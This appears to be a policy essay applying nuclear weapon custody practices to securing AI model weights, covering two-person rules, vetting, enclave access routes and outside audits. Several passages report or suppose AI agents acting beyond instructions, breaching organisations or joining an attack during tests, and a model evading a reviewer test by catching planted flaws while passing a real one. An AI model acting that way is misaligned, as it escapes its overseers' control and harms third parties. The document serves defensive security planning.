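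The Department of Defense's 1996 nuclear weapon rules let crews deviate from safety rules in an emergency, but even then nobody may use a weapon without an authenticated order, and the United States must keep custody until a valid order transfers the weapon. An AI company could similarly list a few actions that no emergency permits, such as releasing a key to a machine outside its inventory or raising the outflow cap.

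To override the system, the engineer could open an emergency request and pick from a few prepared actions, in this case restoring yesterday's approved list. A second person on call, from a different team, would phone her on the number in the staff directory, since an intruder might control her account. He would check the failure on his own screen and approve the request. The system would then restore the list, close the emergency permission after an hour, alert the head of security and record everything in a log that neither the engineer nor the approver can alter. The next day, two people who weren't involved would review what happened.

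If the second person takes 15 minutes to answer, about 21 loads fail, or 2% of the fleet. Most services could tolerate that. NIST warns that dual authorisation carries risks where public safety depends on an immediate response, so a company whose model supports an ambulance service would need more spare copies or a second person permanently on duty.

One person should be able to stop a copy without waiting for a second person's approval, because stopping it exposes nothing. Returning to a version that two people approved earlier is nearly as safe, provided that someone has removed versions with known flaws from the approved list. Otherwise an insider could declare an emergency, restore a flawed version and exploit it.

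### The NSA after 2013

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has tried to apply a two-person rule to its own computers. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) describes the response of the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, as a system in which nobody could access sensitive information without another employee's approval.

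The NSA drew up 40 security measures and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven that presented a higher risk, visiting four sites, and reported in August 2016 that two were effective, three were ineffective and two, including the two-person rule, were partly in place. In practice the rule governed entry to data centres and machine rooms. Staff authorised entry consistently, but the auditors found unlocked server racks inside at three of the four sites. Government Executive (2017) listed the rule among four steps that the agency had implemented, which makes the result sound better than the audit did.

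Measures aimed at software privileges did worse. The NSA set out to reduce the number of people with privileged access without knowing how many there were. It removed access from some of them and made them reapply, but the total then rose. It had also lost track of which staff could move data onto removable media, because its manual list had become corrupted. The agency made all of these staff reapply, treated the number of applications as a reduction from an estimate it couldn't support, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved people grew over the following year. The agency also had not fully installed the technology to monitor what privileged users did.

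The auditors blamed the lack of an overall strategy. The NSA replied that it had been acting urgently after a serious breach, and that no set of measures could eliminate the risk from insiders. Both points seem fair. The agency chose actions it could finish quickly, and most of them would not have limited an administrator working at a keyboard.

The NSA also struggled with the simplest part of its plan, requiring two people for access to data centres and equipment rooms. In 2018 its own inspector general found that the agency had not properly implemented this rule. Defense One (2019) reported the finding, and it appears again in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), almost nine years after the Snowden leak. These public summaries don't give the number of sites at fault or connect the lapses to any theft. Even so, the NSA had vetted staff, a large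 budget and strong reasons to succeed, and a two-person rule is much easier to enforce for doors than for code.

The 2022 report also describes a system that handled sensitive surveillance data but sent nothing to the agency's central audit system for about 18 months. Roughly six months of its records no longer exist. A company that relies on a log of approvals needs an alarm that goes off when the log stops receiving entries. It should also regularly test whether its system blocks attempts to release an unsigned program or make a change with only one approval.

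### Whether two people check less carefully than one

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure, for three reasons. Each added guard raises the chance that one is an insider who can help attackers past the others. This is an example of a common-mode error, a fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Guards may also shirk because each relies on the rest. People who feel well protected may take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

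All of these can affect code review. Ben may skim a change because Carla is careful, and Carla may assume Ben has already checked the dull parts. Ana may submit riskier code because two people will look at it. The checking would then get worse even though the number of approvals stayed the same.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the argument by simulating a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. A simulation can show that these effects are possible, but not how often they occur. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds other effects, including guards who stop feeling like valued members of a team, and cites interviews suggesting that these occurred at some US nuclear power plants after 2001. But he also points out that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful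 thought, not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit.

Some arithmetic supports Bunn. If a single reviewer misses 20% of dangerous changes, two who work independently would both miss only 4%. If each becomes lazier because of the other, the pair still does better than the single reviewer until each misses about 45%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.20. Shirking would therefore have to more than double each reviewer's miss rate before the second person did harm. Shared mistakes are a bigger threat, because the miss rates multiply only if the reviewers' errors are independent.

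Studies of ordinary users show how little attention people can pay to routine requests. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions that phone apps displayed at installation at the time, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about its meaning. In a situation closer to an attack, Microsoft's *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) reports that about 1% of users accept a simple sign-in approval request on the first try.

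Trained custodians probably do better than phone users, but even a 1% error rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. A single approver with that rate has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 false requests. With two independent approvers, the chance that both accept the same false request at least once is 1%. A second approver is therefore worth having, as long as both receive few enough requests to think about each one. The company should also investigate every refusal, so that an attacker never gets 100 attempts.

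A lab can measure its reviewers' error rate by planting false requests and flawed changes, then blocking any that get approved before they are released. If reviewers approve a 500-line change in under a minute, or the same two people always approve each other's work, the second person is probably not providing a real check.

### Whether an AI can be the second person

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May. The figure covers all of that code, so the share in systems that handle weights could be higher or lower. If an AI writes a change and an engineer submits it without studying it, the human reviewer may be the only person who has understood it, and if an AI also does the review, there may be no person who has.

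There is a good case for using AI reviewers. They can read every line at any hour, and they don't get bored by the 40th change of the day. The case is stronger when there is more code to review. If careful people can review 300 lines an hour, a team that writes 2,000 lines a day needs about seven hours of reading from each reviewer, or 20 if AI triples its output. A company that insists on human review of everything may end up with people approving code they haven't read. The two-person rule requires someone who can recognise a wrong step, and an AI that reliably spots a decrypted file would meet that requirement better than an exhausted engineer.

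The objections to counting an AI reviewer as the second person concern its independence. An engineer who can edit the reviewer's instructions can influence its verdict, so the two together amount to one person. Attackers can also hide text in code to mislead the reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues list inputs designed to compromise AI code review among the threats to an SL5 network, and regard detecting them reliably as an unsolved research problem.

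Shared blind spots are the hardest problem. If the same model writes and reviews the code, a flaw it doesn't recognise will pass both times. Suppose the author and reviewer each miss 20% of dangerous changes, including 15% that both miss because of a shared weakness. Review then reduces the share missed only from 20% to about 15%, compared with 4% if their mistakes were independent. Human colleagues who trained at the same company share blind spots too, though probably fewer than two copies of one model do.

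AI systems have also acted beyond their instructions, and a system that does so while holding an approver's credentials could defeat the rule by itself. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, the evaluation group METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

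The SL5 draft lets AI models write and run research experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. Code must be tested and signed before it runs in the enclaves. The draft treats a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider threat, but this version includes no measures specific to misaligned models.

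A sensible policy for now is to have AI reviewers check every change but not count them as one of the two people for any change that can reach the weights. When an AI wrote the change, two humans should read it, because the engineer who submitted it may know no more about it than the reviewers do. An AI reviewer from a different developer would probably share fewer blind spots with the AI that wrote the change. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same logic to network encryption by requiring two devices from different suppliers in series. However, NIST cautions that a greater variety of systems adds complexity and can lead to mistakes.

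A company can partly test whether to relax this policy later. It could plant 100 flawed changes and record who misses which. If people miss 20 and the AI misses 10, about two would get past both if their mistakes were independent. If both miss the same eight, most of the AI's mistakes overlap with people's, and the AI is a weak substitute for a second human. The test doesn't show what would happen if the AI were working against the company, because a model that recognised the planted changes could catch those and let a real one through.

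Requiring two people to read the code that touches the weights is practical only if that code is small. Thiergart and colleagues want weight enclaves to contain only the software they need. At 300 lines an hour, two people could each read 20,000 lines in a combined 133 hours, and after that they would need to read only the changes. If the code grew to a million lines, a first reading would take them 6,700 hours, so the company would have to trust code that no two people had read.

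## Giving engineers access every day

Two people can check the code that handles the weights, but researchers still need to study and improve the model, often several times a day. Nuclear custodians rarely face this problem because few people need to work on a warhead.

### How nuclear custody limits people

The Department of Defense's 1996 rules for nuclear weapons require units to keep the number of people on any operation to the minimum needed. They also forbid training on real weapons, and allow troubleshooting on one only where a rule for that weapon system permits it. Before an operational test, staff must confirm that the test assembly contains no warhead.

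The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers jobs that give unescorted access to certain nuclear materials, facilities and programmes. Other people generally need an escort. Supervisors and medical staff evaluate people in the programme continuously instead of approving them once. Under the federal rule, the department looks for physical or mental disorders that could impair judgement, alcohol abuse, drug use, and anything else that raises a security or safety concern. The rule applies to contractors and job applicants as well as employees.

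The military runs a similar scheme, the Personnel Reliability Program. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes "controlled" positions, which require a Secret clearance, and "critical" positions, which require a Top Secret one. According to The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, staff must also be US citizens, be fully qualified for the post, have had an official verify their reliability, and undergo a new investigation every five years.

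The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) sets separate rules for secrets about the weapons' locks. People must have a general need to know before they are authorised, and a specific need to know before they see or discuss any particular item. An authorised person must constantly attend any material outside a safe or vault. Staff must keep as few copies as the work allows and destroy spare ones as soon as practical.

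### Separating knowledge from access

The order covers Sigma 14, the secrets about how to defeat a weapon's protections or block its authorised use, and Sigma 15, which concerns how the locks are designed and work. The Department of Defense bars people with Sigma 14 access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon, and it tells the military services which of their people have Sigma 14 or Sigma 15 access.

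The ban separates knowledge of how to defeat a weapon's protections from access to the weapon, so a saboteur with that knowledge still has to recruit someone with access. It doesn't presume that the people it excludes are disloyal. It applies only to people with access to Sigma 14, which covers secrets about defeating locks, so someone who knows only how a lock works may still serve on a team.

At an AI company, a similar ban works only if few weight custodians learn of each flaw. Suppose there are 12 custodians and an engineer finds a flaw in the service that signs code. If the head of security tells all 12, the ban stops everyone from handling the weights, but if she tells only the two who will help repair it, the other ten can still handle them. The two can return once the repair is running everywhere, which may take days, while a weakness in a warhead could last until the next refurbishment.

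A company can keep the details of an unrepaired flaw from its custodians, but it can't separate custody from knowledge of attacks much further than that. A nuclear observer can check work against a certified procedure, but no such procedure exists for reviewing new code. The best reviewers know a lot about how weights leak, so a company would be foolish to choose custodians who know little about attacks.

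### Work that needs the real model

Engineers can do some of their work on a dummy file of random numbers with the same shape as the weights. It takes as long to load and fills as much memory as the real weights, so they can use it to test storage, restarts and speed. As with the nuclear test assembly, somebody should confirm that the dummy contains no real weights, for example by generating it outside the enclave from a published recipe.

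A model with random numbers in place of its weights doesn't produce sensible answers, though. To find out why the model gets chemistry questions wrong, or whether compression has made it worse at coding, a team has to run the real weights. Nuclear rules mostly forbid looking for faults on the asset itself, but this is a large part of an AI researcher's job.

But researchers can run a model without having a copy of its weights. A researcher may need the model's answers, its internal activations (the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer), the ability to change it, or the weight file itself. Suppose a company has 200 researchers who each make five requests a day, counting each job as one request no matter how many questions it includes. The split below is an assumption.

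| What the researcher needs | Requests per day | Access route | When people approve | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | A query service, used from outside the enclave | When they grant the account | Transcripts for training an imitation |
| Activations | 120 | An approved analysis tool that runs inside and sends out results | Once per version of the tool | Weights worked out from raw activations |
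| A changed model | 75 | A training job that runs inside, where the new version stays | Once per project | A model with hidden behaviour, or an extra copy to steal |
| The file | 5 | Two custodians do the task inside | Every time | The whole model |

Most research questions are about what the model does, such as how well it writes code or whether it refuses a dangerous request. Researchers can study these by sending and receiving text, which usually fits under an outflow cap of 50 kilobits a second. Large tests can exceed the cap. If 100 of the 800 requests each produced 10,000 answers of 5 kilobytes, the answers would total 5 gigabytes a day, about nine times what the cap allows. The company would have to score those tests inside the enclave and send out only the scores and a sample of answers.

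Suppose the model produces 16,000 activations of 2 bytes each at each of 100 layers for every token. A text of 1,000 tokens then yields 3.2 gigabytes. Sending them out under the same cap would take almost six days.

Raw activations can also reveal the weights. If a step multiplies its input by a single weight, and the input is 2 and the output 6, the weight must be 3. The same method works for a real step, which multiplies thousands of numbers by a large table of weights. If the step takes in 16,000 numbers, its inputs and outputs for 16,000 sufficiently varied tokens are enough to solve for the whole table, apart from rounding errors. The analysis should therefore run inside the enclave and return only a small result, such as a chart. If the company limits each of the 120 results to 10 kilobytes, they total at most 1.2 megabytes a day. At that rate, removing the 125-gigabyte compressed model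 would take 285 years.

A researcher who wants to change a model submits training data and settings. The enclave runs the job, records the new version in the register and gives the researcher a name to use in later queries. Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to wait in a separate staging area until automated screening has cleared it, because poisoned examples could sabotage the model. People then review the flagged data, or a sample of it.

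Five of the 1,000 daily requests involve the weight file itself, for example to convert it for a new type of chip, repair a damaged checkpoint or copy it to a courier's drive. The researcher describes the task, and two custodians carry it out. At 15 minutes per request, this takes 2.5 staff hours a day. Handling all 1,000 requests this way would take 500 staff hours, or more than 62 eight-hour shifts. Even if there were actually 20 file requests a day, they would take only ten staff hours.

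If each researcher also ran ten AI agents that each made 50 requests a day, the company would receive another 100,000 requests a day. Custodians couldn't handle that many, but a query service could handle and log them automatically. Because agents can act beyond their instructions, an agent's account should have access only to the query service by default, even if the researcher who started the agent has wider access.

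### Inside and outside the weight enclave

Under the SL5 draft, weight enclaves hold only the systems that need the weights directly. The enclaves sit inside the larger SL5 network, which has no outside connections. Researchers write code, design experiments and run less sensitive models in the rest of the network. Approved code and queries go into the enclave, and answers and results come out.

Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or just its own racks.

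Many researchers explore a model by coding interactively, which means typing a command, seeing the result and deciding what to type next. The draft bans this inside enclaves because someone with an open session could run a command that nobody else had read, including one that copied the weights. Researchers must instead submit a finished program for testing and signing. They can still work interactively outside the enclave on a less sensitive model, then submit the version that works.

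Hardware on the SL5 network, and everywhere staff can use it from, must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area with no windows except where safety codes require them. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Only people with the highest staff clearance may go in unescorted. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff one level below, must be escorted at all times, and the company logs everything they do.

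This rule also covers the terminals outside the enclave, so it is harder on researchers than it first appears. Each of the 200 researchers would need either the highest clearance or an escort. The draft doesn't set a ratio, but if one escort could watch ten people, the company would need 20 escorts on every shift. If all 200 had the clearance, the group allowed in without an escort would be far larger than a nuclear unit would like, even with the draft's requirement that two cleared people be present at all times. A sensible compromise is to put the enclave behind a second locked door that opens only for the custodians, so that clearance to use a terminal doesn't also give access to the machines that hold the weights.

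### Five staff levels and the nuclear programmes

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job in a company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and ask the company to review the assignments every year.

| Level | Checks before access | Monitoring | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
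| SenL-3 | Same form | More intensive | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Same form, plus interviews with the person and referees | More intensive again | Dual authorisation, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Same as SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Custodian procedures, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Nuclear staff are reinvestigated only every five years, but the company's checks aren't necessarily stricter, because nuclear staff are also evaluated continuously and a company can use only the records that private employers may lawfully see.

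Nuclear programmes also screen closely for health and drinking problems, because someone with poor judgement could cause an accident with a weapon without meaning any harm. Impaired judgement in an engineer is much less of a threat to a file, and a company would have trouble justifying medical checks for a large research team. Debts, threats to relatives and foreign contacts are probably better signs that somebody might copy weights.

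The citizenship requirement is the hardest to transfer. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens, though she described her figures as informal. She also said the industry can't wait for the US clearance process. The SL5 draft leaves open how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to the same standard, and whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow the monitoring it proposes.

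These difficulties bear on the draft's main question about people, which is whether private vetting can be enough against a leading intelligence service. If it can't, a company might get government vetting through classified contracts, or the government might warn it about particular people. Congress could also create new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect that some measures at the highest levels of protection may be impossible without government help.

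Government help would improve vetting without making it reliable. Suppose one of the 200 researchers is a spy, and a check detects 80% of spies but wrongly flags 5% of honest people. It would flag about ten honest researchers and probably the spy, so each flagged person would have about a 7% chance of being the spy. Better records could improve both rates, but most of those flagged would still be innocent unless the false-alarm rate fell below about 0.4%.

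A flag should therefore pause a person's access while someone investigates, as the draft's insider-threat programme allows. The four classes of access make a pause easier to bear, because a researcher who can no longer start training jobs may still be able to send queries, and a custodian can return to ordinary research for a month without losing their job.

### What developers say they do now

Developers publish little about how many of their employees can read the weights. Anthropic says that staff with persistent access to systems that process weights are a known gap in its protections. Its roadmap also gives no externally verifiable results from its trials of isolated environments.

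In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that others were well behind. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. This was a security specialist's impression, not a survey, and practice may have changed since. The Institute for Security and Technology also says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5, though it is promoting a programme to close that gap.

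Published safety frameworks can omit important details. METR's sample *Safety Security Framework* lists encrypted weights and limits on "unmonitored internal access" among its protections. A company could truthfully say the same whether 20 employees could read the weights or 2,000. More useful disclosures would be how many people can read the weights, how many did so last month, and how many used emergency access.

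### What the restrictions cost

Many researchers would object that these restrictions will slow their work and drive them to find ways around the rules. Thiergart said in a talk that the strict compartmentalisation usual in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, but she gave no measurements. The talk predates the SL5 draft she led, which tries to avoid that loss of productivity by keeping most research outside the enclaves.

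If each researcher made five requests a day and each request took an extra two minutes, the company would lose 33 hours of research time a day, or the work of about four full-time researchers. If each request took an extra 30 minutes and the researcher could do nothing else meanwhile, each researcher would lose 2.5 hours, nearly a third of the working day. Losing interactive sessions could slow research more. A researcher who tries 40 small variations in a day would manage eight if each one had to wait an hour for testing and a signature.

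Nuclear institutions have also felt this pressure. Los Alamos stopped taking inventories of many secret documents when it became too much work. In August 2026, the Energy Department announced that it had revised or cancelled about 58 directives so that scientists and technicians could spend more time on their main work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). In its *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), the department promises "more flexible, mission supportive operations" and puts the most protection where the risk is highest. These changes suggest that officials found the old rules burdensome, but they don't show that the rules weakened security. Good evidence on how often AI researchers evade access controls would be more useful, but little of it seems to be public.

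The best reply to the objection is that a company can restrict access to weights without restricting research as much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for research know-how, which is spread across conversations, documents and people's memories, than for weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers. In the example, 995 of 1,000 requests never need the file, so the slow procedure with two custodians would delay at most five. The 800 requests for answers could be as quick as they are today.

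Activations need more thought, because researchers explore them by trial and error. Instead of signing every experiment, the company could sign one tool that lets researchers choose a text, a layer and a calculation from a list. They could then try 40 variations in a day without writing new code. However, researchers will ask for more options, and a tool that accepts any formula they type would in effect allow interactive coding again. If that happens, the limit of 10 kilobytes per result still gives some protection.

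A company could test these rules before imposing them. Thiergart's group is already building mock SL5 data centres with leading developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. A developer could have 20 researchers work under the new rules for a month, compare the number of experiments they finish with a similar group's total, and record every request that the approved routes couldn't meet. Those unmet requests would show where people are most likely to look for a way round the rules.

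### When access starts to drift

Standing exceptions are an early warning that the written rules no longer describe how people work. If half the exceptions are more than a month old, that has already happened. An exception might let one team keep an interactive session open until a deadline, then stay in place because nobody wants to interrupt the team's work. The Department of Energy's order on weapon security grants no exemptions in advance, so a site that wants one must apply for it. An AI company could give every exception an owner and an end date, and close it automatically unless someone makes a new case for keeping it.

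Engineers who make unregistered copies of the weights probably find the approved routes too slow. The company could regularly scan laptops, shared drives and test machines for files above, say, 10 gigabytes and ask their owners to explain them. If it finds a copy, it should delete the copy and find out what the engineer was trying to do, because colleagues with the same problem may have made copies too.

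Emergency access should be rare and irregular. If it rises from two uses a month to ten, clusters before product launches, or comes mostly from one team, staff may have learned that declaring an emergency is quicker than asking. The number of file requests should be monitored too. If it grew from five a day to 50, the custodians would spend a combined 25 hours a day on them and probably start approving them without much thought.

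The number of people with clearance also tends to grow, because managers have more reason to add people than to remove them. A company could cancel any authorisation that goes unused for 60 days, and check whether people who changed teams still have their old access.

A fall in requests can be as worrying as a rise. If 200 researchers normally make 1,000 requests a day and the number drops to 600 while they publish as many results as before, some of them may have found another way to reach the model.

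## Certifying and inspecting the controls

Controls also weaken over time in nuclear organisations. At Los Alamos, for example, staff signed for an inventory that nobody had carried out. To counter this, the US government certifies controls before use and keeps testing them afterwards. Neither step requires a physical asset, so both apply to model weights more easily than guards or stockpile counts do. However, AI companies mostly lack an outsider to do the testing.

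### Certification before use

The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction requires the military services to certify procedures, people, equipment, software, facilities and organisations before any nuclear operation. Certification is a formal finding that each can safely do the nuclear work assigned to it. The services then re-examine all six against the four surety standards throughout the weapon system's life.

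In a weight enclave, the six things to certify might be the courier procedure, the custodians, the device that limits outgoing data, the program that loads the weights, the building and the operating team. The team needs its own certificate because its members could all pass vetting without ever practising an emergency shutdown together.

Software that changes every day is harder to certify. At ten releases a day, the company in the earlier example makes about 2,500 changes a year to the systems that handle weights, and no outsider could examine them all. An outsider could certify the release process and then check a random sample of releases for two genuine approvals. If 5% of releases had skipped the second approval, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% had, the chance would be about 40%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that staff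 don't routinely break the rule, but it could easily miss a single malicious release.

Some changes should always require a new certificate, such as a new type of accelerator, a new connection out of the enclave or a change in who can sign code.

### Inspectors from outside the unit

Under the same instruction, each military service inspects all its certified nuclear units. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets the inspection policy, and a separate agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, trains the inspectors and oversees their work. If a unit is rated unsatisfactory, the service must notify the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear weapons within 24 hours of the closing briefing and describe the deficiencies in detail.

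Each military service inspects its own nuclear units, but the inspectors always come from outside the unit being inspected. A second organisation oversees the inspectors, and unfavourable findings quickly reach an official outside the service.

The Department of Energy's arrangement is closer to an AI company's position, because contractors run the laboratories and plants that build the weapons. Its August 2026 order requires federal field offices to audit the contractors' controls through "competent, independent reviews" and to keep records of the findings and how the contractor resolved them. The order binds contractors through their contracts, so the government can inspect private organisations without passing a new law for each one.

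### Checking for subversion

Inspectors must also consider whether someone altered a component before it arrived. The August order addresses this risk through Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, a programme to prevent, detect and limit the effects of sabotage in weapons and the equipment that makes them. The department and its contractors must assess documented evidence that nobody has subverted a weapon. They evaluate digital controls and codes, and also the testers and tools used in assembly, since a compromised tester could approve a bad part.

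Both departments are extending surety to software and suppliers. The 2024 instruction adds cybersecurity and supply-chain risk to the surety programme, and the annual surety reports to the president or Congress must include the services' assessments of both. The August order requires cybersecurity measures in design, coding, purchasing and production. It also calls for research into efficient ways to detect subversion, which suggests officials don't consider the problem solved.

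AI companies face a similar problem with chips. As Thiergart and colleagues point out in the SL5 draft, an attacker who can modify an accelerator during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the chip refuses unsigned code. They also want companies to physically inspect critical hardware, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards.

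Sampling finds a faulty design or a bad batch much more reliably than it finds a few altered chips. If an attacker altered 16 of the fleet's 16,000 accelerators, which could be enough to collect the whole model, a random sample of 200 would have only an 18% chance of including one. The company would need to test about 2,700 for a 95% chance, and even then the tests might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

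The company's own checking tools need the same scrutiny that nuclear testers get, because an attacker who controls the server that verifies attestation reports can make any machine pass.

### The duty to keep things working

The August order uses the term "denial of authorized use" for any unauthorised act that would stop a weapon from working as intended, which is an attack on the "always" half of the always/never rule. A saboteur could do this by disabling a warhead, without stealing or detonating anything. The order therefore calls for research into ways to assure that weapons will work as designed once someone with authority orders their use.

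A developer has a similar duty to its customers, and the SL5 draft lists availability as a security objective alongside secrecy and integrity. An attacker who can make healthy machines fail attestation can shut down the service without stealing the weights.

Most AI developers can put more weight on preventing misuse, relative to guaranteeing use, than the military can, except where customers rely on the model for something urgent. A nuclear weapon that fails when the president orders its use defeats the purpose of having it. If a running copy of a model stops for an hour, some customers wait longer or go elsewhere, but a developer can't undo the theft of a model.

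### Deciding about safety, security and service together

An AI company, like the military, should not make security decisions without considering their effect on operations. If one copy of a model out of 1,000 fails attestation, the company can stop it. If 400 fail within a few minutes, the cause may be a faulty update or an attack, and stopping them all would shut down 40% of the service.

A rule that keeps machines running whenever many fail at once isn't safe either, because an attacker could cause many failures in order to hide one. The August order calls for "degraded-state response and compensatory controls", meaning a plan for operating while a protection is down and other safeguards to cover the gap.

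When attestation fails, an outflow cap can protect weights for a short time. At 50 kilobits a second, at most 22.5 megabytes can leave the enclave in an hour, or 0.018% of the 125-gigabyte compressed model, so the company could leave the 400 copies running for that hour while staff investigate. With a cap of 1 gigabit a second, it would have to stop them at once, because the whole model could leave within the hour. Staff therefore need to know the cap when deciding how to respond to failed attestation, and anyone proposing to raise it needs to know that the response depends on it.

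Any sign of physical tampering should stop the machine immediately, without the hour's grace, because a cap on outbound data doesn't prevent someone from removing the drives. The company should also replace the key that decrypts the weights, since it is small enough to be sent out under any cap.

The SL5 draft's paired encryption devices on links between sites cause a different conflict. If a broken device blocks all traffic, known as failing closed, the link works only while both devices do. If each device is out of service 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year. A second pair on a parallel link would cut that to about two minutes if failures were independent, but it would double the number of devices to inspect and update. The draft leaves the design of such backups open.

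Security controls can also hinder safety work. Suppose a monitoring system outside the enclave reads the model's full transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour. Under the same cap, it could receive at most 540 megabytes a day, even if nothing else left the enclave. Moving the monitor inside would remove that limit, but it would add software that two people have to review. Someone senior enough to overrule both the security team and the safety team should decide where the monitor runs and record the reasons.

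### Who inspects an AI developer

Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its facilities. Either one may have designed the protections, and both work for a company that loses money while a new building waits for approval.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The private version lacks the outside checks in the nuclear rules, so nobody who receives the officer's certificate can reject it.

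By late 2026, several arrangements brought outsiders into AI companies or proposed to do so:

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Who examines the company | Does it reach weight security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | Not explicitly |
| Illinois law, signed July 2026 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Yes, through the developer's own framework |
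| Embedded evaluators | No | Outside organisations such as METR and Accenture | Only if the agreed scope includes it |
| Federal review before release, June 2026 | No | The federal government | Apparently not |

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls within the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls cover what models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they break into other systems. An auditor could examine all of that without checking who can copy the weights. The accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Companies don't have to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI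 Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its AI safety law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer's published safety framework to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

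The law thus covers weight security, but that text sets no minimum level of protection. An auditor could find that a developer complied if it promised little and kept its promises. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor's report must still describe internal controls and any material departures from the law. The developer publishes a copy with cybersecurity details removed, so the public may not see the findings that matter most for weights.

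MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says developers must report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk. It puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The audits start in 2028, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the necessary auditing expertise still has to develop.

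Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has begun giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, another outside evaluator. METR has already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which list protections for weights, so its work could extend to those protections. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

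These evaluators mostly study how models behave. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, covers the risk that a model covertly works against its developer. An evaluator with employee-like access is also one more insider, and should use the same query services as researchers unless a task requires more access.

The evaluators' independence is also unsettled. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and already runs a joint business group with it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic responded that its previous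 evaluators control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

Some secrecy is reasonable for weight security, since a published weakness helps thieves until the company repairs it. An inspector could publish the result of an inspection immediately and the details after the repair.

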